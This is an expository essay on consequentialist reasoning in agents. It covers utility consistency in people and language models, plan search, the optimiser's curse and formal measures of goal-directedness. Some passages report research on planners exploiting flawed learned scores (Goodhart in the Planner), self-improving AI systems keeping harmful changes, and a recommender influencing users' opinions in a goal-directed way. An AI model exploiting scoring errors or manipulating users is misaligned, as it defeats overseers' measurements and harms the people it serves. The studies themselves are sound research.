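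In some cases, the ranking has to differ from person to person. Most people think Abe shouldn't break a promise just to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Under a ranking that counts all broken promises equally, he should break his, because one broken promise is better than two. The solution is to give Abe a ranking in which his own broken promise is worse than two by other people, and to give Bert and Carl rankings of their own.

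Philosophers who want to keep the structure of consequentialism may welcome this flexibility, but it also means that any behaviour is consistent with "the agent maximises some utility function". The claim can help predict behaviour only if we limit what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are the fruit and money the trader has at the end of the day, she has clearly wasted 3p. If the outcomes of a chess game are a win, a draw and a loss, a program that gives up its queen for nothing is playing badly.

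The limits can also be too strict. A guest who attends a wedding because she promised to may care about keeping her word, and a list of outcomes that left this out would make her look irrational. So the limits should come from evidence about the agent. Yudkowsky's examples usually specify the goal first. In one, a man making decisions for a hospital cares only about the number of lives saved, so one can check whether his spending is consistent with that goal. For AI systems, Bales suggests using knowledge of how developers train them, or assuming that their goals are fairly simple. He adds that one must also limit the beliefs attributed to the agent, since strange enough beliefs can justify any action.

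In experiments, researchers can fix a list of outcomes, estimate an agent's utilities from some of its choices, and test whether those utilities predict its other choices. The agent fails the test if they don't.

### How consistent people are

People fail some well-known tests of this kind. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices involving large sums of money:

| Choice | Option | Chance of 500 million francs | Chance of 100 million francs | Chance of nothing |
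|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First | Risky | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | Safer | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Second | Riskier | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. No utility function over amounts of money allows both. Let the utility of nothing be 0, of 500 million be 1, and of 100 million be u. Preferring the certain 100 million means u > 0.10 + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.10. Preferring the 10% chance of 500 million means 0.10 > 0.11u. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of 100 million, and the second choice differs only in replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing. By the independence axiom, this replacement shouldn't change which option someone prefers.

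Someone who makes these choices could say they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts this as a mathematically proper preference, but argues that it puts how they feel while deciding above what they are deciding about. That may be reasonable when buying a toy, but it is hard to defend when lives are at stake.

Preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, are a more direct contradiction. Offered a choice between a 90% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of £90, people often choose the likelier win, but put a higher price on the long shot when they value each bet separately. Suppose someone with these preferences owns the long shot, prices it at £12 and the likelier win at £8, and will buy or sell at those prices. She will swap the long shot for the likelier win, sell that for £8, and buy the long shot back for £12, which leaves her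 with the same bet and £4 less.

Circular preferences seem to be less of a problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that people sometimes report circular preferences, but mostly between options they value almost equally. Once researchers allow for random variation in people's answers, serious violations of transitivity are rare. Humans may still be less consistent than simpler creatures. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, and suggests that more intelligent agents may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

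### How consistent language models are

The best-known study of consistency in language models is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

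P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the gap between the means, relative to the noise, into a probability. If the means are equal, the probability is 0.5. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability of choosing the option with the higher mean is about 0.84. When tested on comparisons that weren't used for the fit, these utilities gave better predictions for larger models.

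The largest models gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

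The models sometimes chose the same letter, "A" or "B", even when the options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and counting it as a 50–50 preference made the utilities more predictive. But averaging the two orders also removes one kind of inconsistency before the rest is measured. Many of the comparisons were also easy. The list included both receiving $10 and a devastating asteroid impact, and an agent needs only a rough set of values to rank those consistently.

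Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a harder test. A model that chooses a new hospital over a new park should also choose a better hospital over the same park. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which left 100 seven-step "ladders" after checks. The models compared every step with the same 30 outside statements. A consistent model should choose a better step at least as often as a weaker one. On average, the 16 model configurations did this without any reversals in only 59.5% of cases. They nearly always ranked the steps correctly when comparing them with each other, so they could tell which versions were better.

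Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family were not reliably more consistent, whereas reasoning before answering helped all three:

| Model | Sequences without a reversal, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Even a fall from 50% to 48% at one step counts as a failure on this test, but a model passes if it chooses every step equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its choices changed unusually little from step to step, which may have helped.

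Two other studies from 2026 support the original finding, at least in part. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two pieces of office work, and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. This result and the one from the ladders may both be right, because Wang and colleagues compared models of very different ability, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and used very different types of tasks. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, and people also contradict themselves most when the options are close.

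Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the original method with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the incentive preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an instruction to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better work. They did take the sponsor's cause into account, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful.

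A consequentialist reasoner would have tried harder if it wanted the high-ranked outcome and expected better work to make that outcome more likely. The models may not have expected better work to help, or their questionnaire answers may not reflect anything they pursue elsewhere. In either case, consistent answers are poor evidence that a model will act on them.

Ranking outcomes consistently also doesn't guarantee consistency about how much better one is than another. Ford and colleagues tested the kind of system that uses a language model to estimate what a user would pay for something and then acts on the estimate. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $250 for one hotel room and $200 for another, and both cost $150. To be consistent, it should also estimate that the second room would have to be $50 cheaper for the user to be indifferent between them. Six models' answers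 about flights, apartments and hotels showed large inconsistencies, which averaging over repeated questions didn't remove. The inconsistencies were largest between valuing items separately and comparing them directly, much as in human preference reversals. None of these studies gave people and models the same choices, so they don't show which are more consistent.

### Consistent rankings can be bad ones

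A ranking of outcomes can be consistent and still be terrible. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The problem is the ranking's content, so making it more consistent would only make the model apply it more reliably. Inconsistency also does not imply malice, since a generous person may give £50 to save one animal but refuse to give £20 to save a hundred.

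Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting an agent requires both reasonable values and enough consistency to predict what it will do in new situations. They found that the models they studied were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that this may reflect real disagreement in the text the models learned from. A developer could remove the inconsistency by training a model to always take one side, but this wouldn't show that the side was right.

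Training can directly change how a model ranks outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it hadn't seen in training. Whether this improved the model's values depends on how good the assembly's judgments were and how well the simulated citizens represented real ones.

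## Finding a plan and choosing it

The traveller who didn't think of the neighbour's free lift missed the best option. Finding good plans is hard because the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With 30 options at each step, there are 900 plans of two steps, 810,000 of four, and about 590 trillion of ten. A computer checking a million plans per second would need almost 19 years to check all the ten-step plans. Search methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking most plans.

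### Forwards, backwards and through subgoals

Forward search starts from the present. The agent lists the actions it could take, predicts the situation each would lead to, lists the actions available in those situations, and so on. The possibilities form a tree, with a branch for every sequence of actions. The agent stops at some depth, judges the situations at the ends of the branches, and takes the first step towards the best one. In a game, it also has to account for its opponent's moves. Traditional chess programs such as Stockfish assume the opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for the program.

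Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip some branches without changing the move it chooses. Suppose a chess program has established that moving its knight keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It then considers moving its bishop and finds a reply that lets the opponent win a rook. It can ignore every other reply to the bishop move, because this one already makes the move worse than moving the knight.

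Other shortcuts are more likely to miss good plans. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a proposal that people abandon a whole branch of possible plans once they reach a point on it that looks unpromising. This saves effort, but it misses plans that begin with a loss, such as giving up a queen to force checkmate.

Backward chaining starts from the goal. The agent asks what would bring the goal about, then what would bring that about, until it reaches something it can do now. Someone who has to be in Lisbon by noon might find that only the nine o'clock flight arrives in time, that they must be at the airport by half past seven, and that the last suitable train leaves at 6.40. They don't have to consider the hundreds of other things they could do that morning. The method works well when few routes lead to the goal. It is much less useful in the middle of a chess game,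 because an enormous number of positions are checkmate and most can't arise from the current one.

A subgoal divides a long search into shorter ones. If an agent knows the state that a good four-step plan reaches after two steps, it can search for a way to that state and then for a way from there to the goal. Each search covers 900 plans, so the agent examines 1,800 in total instead of 810,000. But it will never find a plan that avoids the halfway state. A traveller who always goes to the central station first won't discover the direct bus from the next street. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning, and this model predicted people's choices of subgoal well in a large experiment.

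### Search guided by learned estimates

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, uses what it has learned from earlier games to decide which moves to explore. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

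The program then simulates many continuations. At each position it favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the network estimates the result from there, and the program includes this estimate in the average for every move that led there. After the simulations, the program plays a move it visited often.

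The move probabilities limit the breadth of the tree, and the estimates of the result limit its depth. If only 3 of the 30 moves at each step are worth considering, the number of four-step sequences falls from 810,000 to 81. If the network's estimates are good enough for the program to stop after two steps, only 9 sequences remain. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the match was not a fair comparison of search methods, but it does show that a far smaller search can win if it examines the right positions.

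AlphaZero learns these estimates by playing against itself. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates closer to the game results. The improved network then makes the next search more effective.

### Searching in words

A language model planning a product launch searches for a plan by writing, because it lacks the list of possible moves and the exact model of their effects that a chess program has. It proposes a plan, predicts what would follow, and revises the plan or starts again if it finds a problem. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as a memory where it can keep and compare several options. A page of this text may contain some forward search, some backward chaining and a few subgoals. But nothing ensures that the model will consider every important option or return to one that it dropped. The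 text also may not accurately show how the model reached its answer, so researchers have to test that separately.

Developers can also run the search from outside the model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a random search for high-scoring answers. If a model produces a good plan in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then 20 attempts will include at least one good plan 88% of the time. The extra attempts only help if the scoring model gives a good plan the highest score.

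### Planning and habit

An agent doesn't have to search every time it acts. Arbital gives the example of a rat that has learned a maze and repeats the turns that led to food before. An AI system that plays Pong may also have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle and just repeat what won last time. Researchers call this model-free choice, as opposed to model-based choice, in which the agent predicts the results of its actions.

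Habit and planning can produce the same behaviour until something changes. If someone blocks a corridor, a rat that relies on habit will run into the barrier. A rat that has a model of the maze and can see the barrier can work out another route before it starts to run. In the earlier example, engineering works might make the train worth 65 to the traveller and leave the taxi at 70. A traveller who reads about the works and plans will take the taxi. One who takes the train out of habit will lose 5 on each trip, perhaps until enough missed flights change the habit.

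Habits are also useful because they are fast and can work even when the agent doesn't understand why. A cook can follow a recipe without knowing any chemistry. An agent with a bad world model may do better by repeating what has worked than by acting on its predictions. Many capable agents combine habits with planning. AlphaZero's move probabilities are rather like habits, and its search checks them against the position on the board.

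### When to stop thinking

Planning takes time and energy, and the world keeps changing while an agent plans. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone, which must either use power to stay in place while it thinks or drift. An agent therefore has to decide both what to do and how much to think about it. The study of the second decision is called metareasoning.

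*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) expresses the trade-off as a formula. In the notation used for expected utility above, the agent should choose the computation c for which this is highest:

maxₐ Σₒ P_c(o | do(a)) × U(o) − cost(c)

P_c is the agent's forecast after it has done the computation, so the first part is the expected utility of the action that then looks best. Since the agent can't know in advance what it will conclude, it has to average over the conclusions it might reach. It should stop thinking when no further computation is worth the time and other resources it would use.

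Suppose the train's 0.80 chance of arriving in time is an average over two kinds of day. On half of all days the chance is 0.95, which makes the train worth 90, and on the other half it is 0.65, which makes it worth 60. A traveller who doesn't check which kind of day it is takes the train and gets 75 on average. A traveller who checks takes the train on good days and gets 90, and takes the taxi on bad days and gets 70, which averages 80. Checking is worth 5, so the traveller should do it if it costs less than that. But if the taxi cost 35 instead of 20, it would be worth 55, and the train would be better on both kinds of day. Checking would be worth nothing, however much it improved the forecast, because it couldn't change the choice.

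Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, and Lin concludes that doing this optimally is impractical in general, so agents have to approximate. People seem to do this reasonably well, since *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that how long players think depends on how much they stand to gain from thinking.

### The optimiser's curse

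Considering more plans makes an agent more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find a bad one that looks good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose that every plan is worth 0, and that the agent's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the highest one, which is usually an overestimate. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans appears to be worth about 1.5, the best-looking of 100 about 2.5, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2. If the errors were independent, an agent that examined all 810,000 four-step plans would find one that seemed to be worth about 4.8. The agent gains nothing from the extra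 search, because every plan is worth 0. The average overestimate grows more and more slowly as the number of plans, N, increases, and never exceeds √(2 log N).

The result holds even when the plans aren't equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The plan the agent picks has an estimate at least as high as the truly best plan's, and a true value no higher. The agent therefore overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as it overestimates the best plan, and its error on the best plan is 0 on average.

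The problem is smaller when the plans differ more in value. If three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors are the same as before, the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) If the plans are worth −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07. Errors that affect all the plans equally don't influence the choice. For example, a traveller who overestimates how long check-in takes will be too pessimistic about both the train and the taxi.

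The curse can occur even with a single option if the agent acts only when its estimate is high enough. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that do well on a test. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1 point, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases the test overstates the change's value by about 1.5 points on average, so a loss of 1 point looks like a gain of half a point.

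### Correcting the estimates

An agent can overestimate a plan and still be right to choose it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse concerns how optimistic the agent is about its choice. If the agent knows equally little about every plan, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But the agent should expect less from it than the estimate, which matters if the agent has to set a budget or decide whether to act at all.

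But the agent may choose the wrong plan if some estimates are less reliable than others, because unreliable estimates are more likely to be very high. Smith and Winkler's solution is to combine each estimate with what the agent would have expected before the analysis, using Bayes' rule. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is:

m + α(V − m), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

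V is the original estimate and m is the average value of plans of this kind. τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the correction brings it to the average.

Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A speculative plan has an estimate of 3 with an error of 2, and a well-tested plan has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5. For the speculative plan, α is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so its corrected value is 0.6. For the well-tested plan, α is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its corrected value is 1.2. The well-tested plan is the better choice, although its original estimate was half the speculative plan's. If every plan is truly worth 0, then τ is 0, and the correction lowers the estimate for the best-looking of 1,000 plans from 3.2 to 0.

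It is hard to know m, τ and σ. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from, and for a new type of plan there may be no good answer. The agent can also collect new evidence about the plan it ranked highest. Errors in this evidence did not influence the selection, so they are as likely to be negative as positive.

### Harder search and flawed scores

Errors are most dangerous when a search can steer towards them. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied this in simulated robots that planned with an exact model of the physics, so their forecasts were correct. But the robots ranked plans using a scoring model trained on comparisons between examples of behaviour, some of them made by people. A setting controlled how hard the robots searched, meaning how strongly they favoured the highest-scoring plans.

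In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer using a scoring model trained on 300 human comparisons. It succeeded in all 20 runs when it searched gently and in none when it searched hard. Across the tasks, the scoring models agreed with 75% to 97% of comparisons they hadn't seen in training, so accuracy on ordinary examples did little to predict this kind of failure. With 2,000 computer-generated comparisons, harder search no longer caused failure on the drawer task, but it still reduced the true score from 977 to 319 on a task that involved sliding a plate.

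Searching harder usually helped when the robots used the true score instead. A hopping robot still did worse, because it planned only 20 steps ahead and its plans didn't account for falls that came later.

Bakshi and Bose also prove that if a planner chooses the highest-scoring of N plans, the true gain over an average plan can fall short of the apparent gain by at most σ√(N − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring errors across those plans. For 256 plans this limit is about 16σ, while independent normal errors would cause an average overestimate of only about 2.8σ. Errors concentrated on the plan that the search picks can therefore do much more damage than random ones. One remedy is to search less hard when σ is large. In the drawer and plate tasks, this was safe but gave the robots no benefit from planning, since they kept only 86% to 94% of the score they got by imitating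 demonstrations.

Searching more by sampling more answers from a language model sometimes keeps improving the result and sometimes harms it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) attributes the difference to whether the very highest scores go to correct or incorrect answers. If the scores of incorrect answers vary a lot, a few of them may beat every correct answer, and a larger sample is more likely to include one. The type of search may matter less than its strength. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that improve a plan step by step with planners that sample many plans at random. All of them overestimated their plans by similar amounts.

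### Which part failed

Faults in search, forecasting and ranking can combine in ways that make them hard to tell apart. Suppose the traveller could also take an earlier train, which costs 10 and arrives in time with probability 0.98. This option is worth 98 − 10 = 88, compared with 75 for the later train and 70 for the taxi. The table shows the effect of three faults: overlooking the earlier train, believing that the later train's chance of arriving in time is 0.70 instead of 0.80, and ignoring the fares.

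| Options considered | Believed chance for the later train | Fares | Choice | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 | Counted | Earlier train | 88 | 0 |
| All three | 0.70 | Counted | Earlier train | 88 | 0 |
| All three | 0.80 | Ignored | Earlier train | 88 | 0 |
| Later train and taxi | 0.80 | Counted | Later train | 75 | 13 |
| Later train and taxi | 0.70 | Counted | Taxi | 70 | 18 |
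| Later train and taxi | 0.80 | Ignored | Taxi | 70 | 18 |
| Later train and taxi | 0.70 | Ignored | Taxi | 70 | 18 |

Overlooking the earlier train makes the traveller's result worse by 13. The wrong forecast then makes it worse by another 5, because the taxi looks better than the later train. If the traveller considers all three options, neither the wrong forecast nor ignoring the fares changes the result, because the earlier train still ranks first. If the traveller considers only the taxi and the later train, using the wrong forecast and ignoring the fares is no worse than making just one of those mistakes.

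A second mistake can cancel the first. Suppose a traveller who has overlooked the earlier train and is too pessimistic about the later one also counts every fare twice. The later train now seems to be worth 70 − 10 = 60 and the taxi 90 − 40 = 50, so the traveller takes the train and gets 75 instead of the 70 from the taxi. Correcting only the double counting would make the traveller's choice worse.

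We therefore often can't say how much of a loss each fault caused. The traveller with the wrong forecast who ends up in the taxi loses 18. Correcting the forecast would recover 5 of that and pointing out the earlier train would recover all of it, so the two amounts add up to more than the total loss. A score of 70 could also come from a traveller who misjudges trains or from one who ignores money, and the two need different advice. To tell them apart, we have to test each ability separately, by showing the traveller the missing option, asking how likely the train is to arrive in time, and asking how much they would pay for a better chance.

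Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, ran this kind of test on simulated robots. Each robot used a world model to predict the results of many sequences of actions, and chose the sequence whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. When a robot failed, the researchers took a sequence they knew would work and scored it with the robot's own system. If it scored better than every sequence the robot had considered, the search was at fault, and if not, the scoring was.

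Whether the search was at fault depended on the task. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. In a set of tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door, the known solution never scored better than the robot's choice, and the cause of failure was poor forecasting. When the researchers scored the real results, a success scored better than a failure 94% of the time, but when they scored the predicted results, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Making the search four times larger brought robots closer to their goals only on tasks where the search had been at fault, and the improvement was clear for only one of the world models. No one could have predicted from the success rates alone where a larger search would help.

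A single score for forecasting can be just as misleading. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) used a small grid world in which an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They compared two world models whose total prediction errors differed by only 1%, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. The better model's errors were all in details that didn't affect the task, such as the position of a distracting object, while most of the damage from the worse model came from errors about where the agent and the key were.

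## Telling reasoning about consequences from behaviour that only resembles it

Tests of forecasting, ranking and search make sense only for systems that choose based on predicted outcomes. Many systems reliably reach an outcome without choosing this way. Pseudoconsequentialist systems such as natural selection behave as if they chose this way, but they make no explicit forecast and only repeat what led to the outcome in the past. According to Arbital, this works as long as the environment stays roughly the same.

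People evolved a desire for sex because sex led to children. Contraception changed the environment by breaking that link, but human genes didn't change in response. An agent that understood contraception and wanted as many descendants as possible would have refused it as soon as it became available. Natural selection can respond only over many generations, as people who have more children pass on more of their genes.

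The same thing happens with simpler systems when someone changes what their actions lead to:

| System | Change | Immediate response | What could eventually correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong program that repeats moves that won before | Up and down swap on the controls | Moves the paddle away from the ball | More training |
| Rat that runs a maze out of habit | Someone moves the food to another corridor | Runs to the old corridor | More trials |
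| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | Turns the heater on when the room is cold, which makes it colder | A new design |

### A test and its conditions

These cases suggest testing a system by changing what an action leads to, telling the system about the change, and seeing whether its choice changes before it has had any practice. The rat that sees a blocked corridor and works out another route before it runs would pass.

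Failure to adjust to a change is evidence against planning only if the system had information about the change. A rat that plans will still run into a new barrier it can't see.

The change also has to affect which action is best. If the blocked corridor was never on the best route, a good planner and an agent acting from habit will both carry on as before.

Finally, the change has to be new to the system. Suppose developers train a Pong program on both versions of the controls, with a light showing which is in use. When the light changes, the program may switch at once from one habit to the other without predicting anything. Preparing a separate habit for every change an experimenter might think of is much harder, so passing many varied tests is better evidence of prediction than passing one. The theorems on world models rely on the same idea.

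A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the system may not plan at all, or it may have misunderstood the change, predicted its effects badly or given the outcome no weight.

### Devaluation experiments in animals

Psychologists have run a version of this test on rats since the early 1980s. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind without doing anything. The researchers then took the lever away and made some rats ill after they ate the food it had produced, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the researchers put the lever back, the rats that had learned to dislike its food pressed it less than the others did.

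The lever produced no food during this final stage, so the rats couldn't learn from experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had learned separately that pressing the lever produces a certain food and that this food is now bad, and they had to combine the two facts. If reward had simply strengthened the habit of pressing, the illness would have made no difference. The rats that disliked the free food show that illness in general wasn't the cause.

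This experiment, called outcome devaluation, changes how much the animal wants the outcome, whereas the test above changes what the action leads to. Both depend on a link between the action and a predicted result. Psychologists can also break that link by delivering food just as often when the rat doesn't press. But the rat has to learn this from experience, so a slow fall in pressing might reflect ordinary learning rather than prediction.

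Adams reported in 1982 that practice could remove the effect. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing at much the same rate. The same animal can therefore choose by consequences at first and by habit later, so a test result applies only to a particular behaviour at a particular time. It isn't clear how well this finding extends to people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that they had tried to produce habits in people through longer training in five experiments and had failed each time.

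### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of test into a formal definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise on the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left.

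If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse knows this. The two probabilities swap, so an agent that wants cheese will switch to the left. If the experimenter had only lowered the chance from 90% to 60%, going right would still have been better, with a probability of 0.55, and we could not have told from the mouse's unchanged choice whether it was reasoning about consequences.

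A switch in behaviour could also be a reflex, such as running towards the smell of cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a second check, in which the choice no longer affects the outcome. For example, a conveyor belt might carry the mouse to a random square whatever it does. If the mouse knows this and its choice still depends on where the cheese is, it isn't choosing for the sake of the result.

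Similar interventions can show which outcomes the mouse wants for their own sake. Suppose the mouse gets cheese equally often on either side. If it wanted to be on a particular square only to get cheese, it will stop adapting to changes in the ice, because its position no longer affects how often it gets cheese.

By this definition, a rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. People usually are agents, since they change their behaviour when someone tells them its consequences have changed. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Likewise, a program that has finished learning to play Pong is generally not an agent, but the whole training process is.

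Natural selection would also count if we allow it enough generations to respond. The definition therefore groups some pseudoconsequentialist systems with explicit planners. Kenton and colleagues accept this result, and consider it an important insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. To identify consequentialist reasoning in the narrower sense, we must also require that the system respond without retraining, redesign or further trials. Language models complicate the distinction between trained systems and training processes, because a model whose training has ended can still respond to a change that a user describes in the prompt.

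The definition can also show what a system is trying to influence. Researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks a user model predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers may build the user model from past clicks. In that case, if recommendations started to sway people differently, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the definition, the recommender would therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

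Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies all the agents in a system, but only under strong assumptions. The agents must always choose the best option and break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to change how each part of the system works, and the agents must be aware of the changes. This may be feasible in a computer simulation, but not in a government or a company. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it can't show whether one system is more goal-directed than another.

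### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn his idea into a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision with n options, the score is:

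max over β of the average of [ log π_β(choice) − log(1/n) ]

π_β is the probability that an imperfect agent with this utility function would make the choice. It is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so β measures competence. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a higher β chooses the best option more often. The researchers use whichever β fits the system best, so that a clumsy agent can still get credit for pursuing a goal.

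Suppose a mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β predicts exactly this, and the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the reversed utility function predicts its behaviour equally well.

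The score is 0 for goals the system can't affect, and it is lower for easy goals than for hard ones. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the area, an optimal agent's score fell, because more policies would have done well, so its success was weaker evidence that it was trying to reach the goal.

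A thermostat gets the highest possible score for keeping a room at its set temperature, as long as the heater works normally. The trained Pong program and the rat with a habit also score highly in familiar conditions. Natural selection would too, if we treat an organism's traits as the choices and reproduction as the goal. So we can't use the score to determine whether a system forecasts anything. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from ones that predict behaviour only in particular conditions.

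Like the claim that an agent "maximises some utility function", the score depends on what we count as an outcome. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if we count its own actions as the outcome. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say we learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A goal-directed system may also score badly only because nobody thought to test for its real goal.

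### Optimisation power and resources

Yudkowsky proposed a measure that ignores the system's choices and looks only at the result. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he suggests listing all the possible outcomes, ranking them by the system's preferences, and finding what share of them are at least as good as the one that happened. The smaller the share, the more powerful the optimisation. One can express this in bits:

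optimisation power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 of possible outcomes scores 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and one in the top millionth scores about 20. If a room could be at any of 32 temperatures and a thermostat keeps it at the best one, that outcome scores log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

The number of bits depends on how finely we divide the temperature range. With half-degree steps, there would be about 64 possible temperatures, and the thermostat would score 6 bits for the same behaviour. It would also score those bits if the room would have stayed at that temperature without it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, which describes how likely each outcome would be if the agent did nothing. If the room would have been at the best temperature half the time without a thermostat, measuring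 against this default gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

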